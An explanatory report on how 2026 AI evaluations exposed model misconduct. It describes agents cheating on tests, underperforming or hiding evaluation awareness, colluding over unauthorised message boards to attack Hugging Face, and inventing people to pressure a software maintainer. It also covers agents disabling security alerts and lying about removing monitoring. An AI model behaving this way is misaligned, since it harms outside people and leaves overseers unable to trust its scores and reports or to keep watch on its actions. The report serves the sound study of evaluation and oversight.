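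OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, has a section on how Astra reasons about the way it will be graded or rewarded. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations. The card now says that finding no failures in testing does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should also consider the findings on evaluation awareness. OpenAI also clarified which tests it had built after training. A model can't have learned to pass a particular test that didn't exist when it was trained, though it may still recognise the type.

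Reading a model's reasoning is the obvious way to check for evaluation awareness, but the reasoning may become less informative. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. This finding concerns capability and doesn't show that Astra evades monitoring without being told to. Still, it gives evaluators less reason to conclude that a model hasn't noticed a test because its reasoning never mentions one. A model that has noticed could deliberately underperform, which would make its capability score misleading too.

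Some evidence suggests that models' reasoning can differ from what they tell people. In part of its sabotage study, AISI gave models an unfinished task whose history already included reasoning about sabotage. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning conflicted with what it presented to the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know why Mythos Preview differed so much. The researchers could detect the conflict only because the model had written down its reasoning.

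## What the conduct of AI systems in 2026 showed

A capability test produces a score and a record of what the model did, and the record can reveal tendencies that the score does not. In 2026, evaluators read records from tests that were not designed to measure conduct and found that models had cheated to get better results and, in two cases, had attacked people or companies outside the test.

### Three scores for one model

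In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

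METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task as set. On one task, Sol extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated such runs.

**GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, from METR**

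| How METR treats cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. But METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Its tasks can't reliably measure a horizon anywhere near 270 hours, and discarding the runs in which Sol cheated leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even the lowest figure depends on METR having caught the cheating. METR instead relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

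A model's score can depend heavily on how the evaluator treats cheating. Suppose a model is set ten long tasks. It works honestly on four, solving two of them, and passes the other six by cheating. Its score is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The correct figure depends on how many of the six it could have solved honestly, which the test didn't measure. If the model cheats only when it is stuck, 20% is about right, but if it cheats whenever that is quicker, it might have been able to solve all six.

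Harding and Sharadin's procedure would discard the six runs, because they weren't attempts at the intended task. This works well if the model is equally likely to cheat on any task, but if it cheats mostly on the hardest ones, the remaining tasks are too easy and the score is too high. An evaluator therefore can't estimate what such a model can do without knowing when it tends to cheat. Pushing a model to succeed is supposed to remove the influence of its inclinations, but in this case it gave the model a reason to cheat.

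The record is also direct evidence of conduct, at least in tests. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so Sol wouldn't cheat at exactly the same rate in ordinary work. The rate is most relevant to customers who tell a coding assistant to make a program pass automatic checks, since the assistant then has a similar reason to cheat.

Other models besides Sol behaved this way. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* (secureainow) reports that METR had collected 44 incidents in which agents deceived their operators or went beyond their tasks, and had found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks. In a June progress report, METR (2026) concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions. It gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations. This is reasonable if the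 question is whether agents ever do such things in earnest, but a benchmark with a fixed number of scenarios is better for measuring how often they do.

If difficulty makes a model more likely to cheat, difficulty affects both the model's capability score and its conduct. In Voudouris and colleagues' terms, difficulty is then both a task demand, because it reduces the model's chance of succeeding honestly, and an incentive, because it gives the model more reason to cheat.

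### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents taking a capability test attacked a real company. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can turn a known flaw in a program into a successful break-in. Each agent had to use one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Contrary to the test designers' intent, an estimated 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into through the specified flaw.

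Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

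METR found that the systems seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They had already found a way to produce the required data without breaking into anything, but they had concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would examine how they got the data and disqualify them. In fact, OpenAI hadn't included that check. If the systems had handed in the data, they would have received full marks, and anyone who saw only the scores would have credited them with break-ins they hadn't carried out.

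The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. One agent judged the attack malicious and did not take part. A written test of whether an agent could recognise wrongdoing would therefore have done little to predict which agents would join.

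The agents' ultimate ends are harder to identify, since many ends can fit the same behaviour. Most of what they did fits a desire for a passing score, earned or not. But some agents gathered information for the others by running experiments that could ruin their own results. Many of these agents had little to lose, because they had nearly used up their computing budget or thought they had already disqualified themselves. Another agent, which thought it would probably pass, dropped an experiment because it might spoil its own result. This suggests that this agent, at least, put its own score ahead of helping the group.

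How common the behaviour was depends on which agents we count. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. The attackers were about 58% of the agents that used the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, though some only briefly. A developer who wants to know how often such a test will end in an attack needs the first figure. The last figure is more relevant to what an agent does when it finds others already organising an attack. The agents that never found the board provide little evidence about this, because they had no opportunity to join.

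The 700 agents also don't count as 700 independent observations, because they were copies of two models that read one another's messages and gave one another assignments. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated these assignments as legitimate instructions. If so, the attack partly resulted from a useful habit applied in the wrong situation, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the right after the coin had moved. But several researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, which is better evidence of a lasting tendency than anything that happened during those few days.

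METR and OpenAI agreed that the investigation would not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover both questions. Because the transcripts were so long, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse them. Sol sometimes adopted the agents' point of view uncritically, and METR can't rule out that it lied.

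### AISI's runs on the open internet

A few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, AISI discovered that agents had acted against real people during one of its own tests. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had set seven models a security challenge on simulated networks, across 122 runs. To measure the most they could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous computer activity. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

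In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used program and invented people to press the program's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

By AISI's counts, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. The runs weren't independent, however. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Without that first agent, the rate for Mythos 5 might have been much lower and closer to Sol's.

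A mistake in the test's instructions was also partly responsible. In some runs, it led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. AISI had accidentally reproduced the design of *PropensityBench*, in which the permitted method never works. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed, so the mistake doesn't explain all of the misbehavior.

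AISI hadn't told the agents not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people. Most human security testers wouldn't need to be told, but they would know whether the people they were writing to were real. AISI says it can't yet be certain when the agents knew this. The agent's attempt to hide what it had done shows that it took other people's reactions into account, but it might have done the same if it thought the situation was fictional. AISI's later simulated attacks put no outsiders at risk, but made it even harder to know how a model would act if it thought the victims were real.

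None of the agents tried to break out of the secure environment that separated them from AISI's other systems. They may have been unwilling to, or they may not have needed to because they already had internet access. AISI thinks they acted as they did to complete the challenge, and that deception was a means of doing so. It knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and says it can't estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

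### A model withheld because of its conduct

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. The *New York Times* also reported that the model fell short of safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model didn't meet the requirements for staying within its task, getting authorisation and communicating with the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*.

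Gangwar writes that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in doing tasks without human help. The model's abilities would have been a reason to release it, but they may also have made its conduct more important, because an agent that works alone for longer has more opportunities to exceed its instructions before anyone notices.

OpenAI gave up a launch it had presumably spent a lot of money preparing, which is evidence that it took its own findings seriously. The decision doesn't show how often the model misbehaved or how it compared with models already in use. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had presented Sol as the company's new flagship, although METR had found that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra may have behaved considerably worse, or OpenAI may have become stricter after the attack on Hugging Face.

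OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra and described it and the new Sol model as its most capable yet for cybersecurity. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's finding that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness. The blogger argues that similar results therefore indicate that alignment has worsened, because tests are becoming more misleading over time. That may be right, but the model may also behave about as well as GPT-6 Astra and simply mention more often that it is being tested.

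### Counting and disclosing incidents

Real incidents avoid one weakness of staged tests, because nobody wrote the scenario to provoke misconduct. Their main weakness is that we often don't know how many times agents had a similar opportunity and behaved well. The Loss of Control Observatory, which collects reports from users of the social media site X, counted more than 300 cases in July, nearly twice as many as in June, according to AInauten's *Sharp rise in incidents of AI escaping users' control, research finds*. If people also used agents nearly twice as much in July, the number of cases per use didn't change. News of the attack on Hugging Face may also have made people more likely to report their own problems.

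By August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) was describing a growing number of disclosures. That number depends on how hard companies look for incidents and how much they publish. If two companies each have 100 incidents, and one detects 60 and publishes 50 while the other detects 10 and publishes 5, the second will seem ten times safer. Disclosure can also come late. UA.News reports that Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell them that one of its agents had gained access to government systems while researching health spending.

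Independent researchers usually need a company's permission to publish what they learn from it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about Sol and could remove non-public information from the report on the Hugging Face attack. METR says that the approval process didn't change its conclusions about Sol, and that OpenAI removed nothing important from the Hugging Face report apart from the cases METR noted. But METR also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

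More recent work has had similar restrictions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's account of misalignment using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. It did redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). That assessment was about the speed of research rather than the conduct of models, but it shows how much readers may have to take on trust.

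A fall in the number of incidents could be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If later models showed far fewer signs of misconduct, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. The reason for worry seems stronger than the reason for reassurance, since detecting open misconduct is some evidence that monitoring works, but not much evidence that it would detect misconduct a model tries to hide. METR says that checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which evaluators don't usually get when they test a model before release.

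### Tendencies and misread instructions

Two incidents at OpenAI in October illustrate another difficulty. On 3 October, an employee told an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol not to send any messages about its task. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that the agent took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the company's security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a monitoring system while moving a program, then told the user it hadn't. OpenAI said it was assessing whether its agents had a propensity to evade monitoring.

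The first agent may have interpreted its instruction too broadly, like a new employee who is asked to keep the office quiet and turns off the fire alarm. A misread instruction is less likely to explain the second agent's false statement, though that agent may have lost track of what it had done.

OpenAI could investigate the first case by repeating the task with three groups of agents. It could tell the first group not to send messages, tell the second the same but add that security alerts must stay on, and give the third no instructions about messages. If only the first group switched off the alerts, they probably misunderstood the instruction. If agents in the other groups also switched them off, mainly when the alerts would have exposed a shortcut they had taken, that would be much better evidence of a tendency to evade monitoring. For the test to work, the agents would have to believe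 the tasks were ordinary work.
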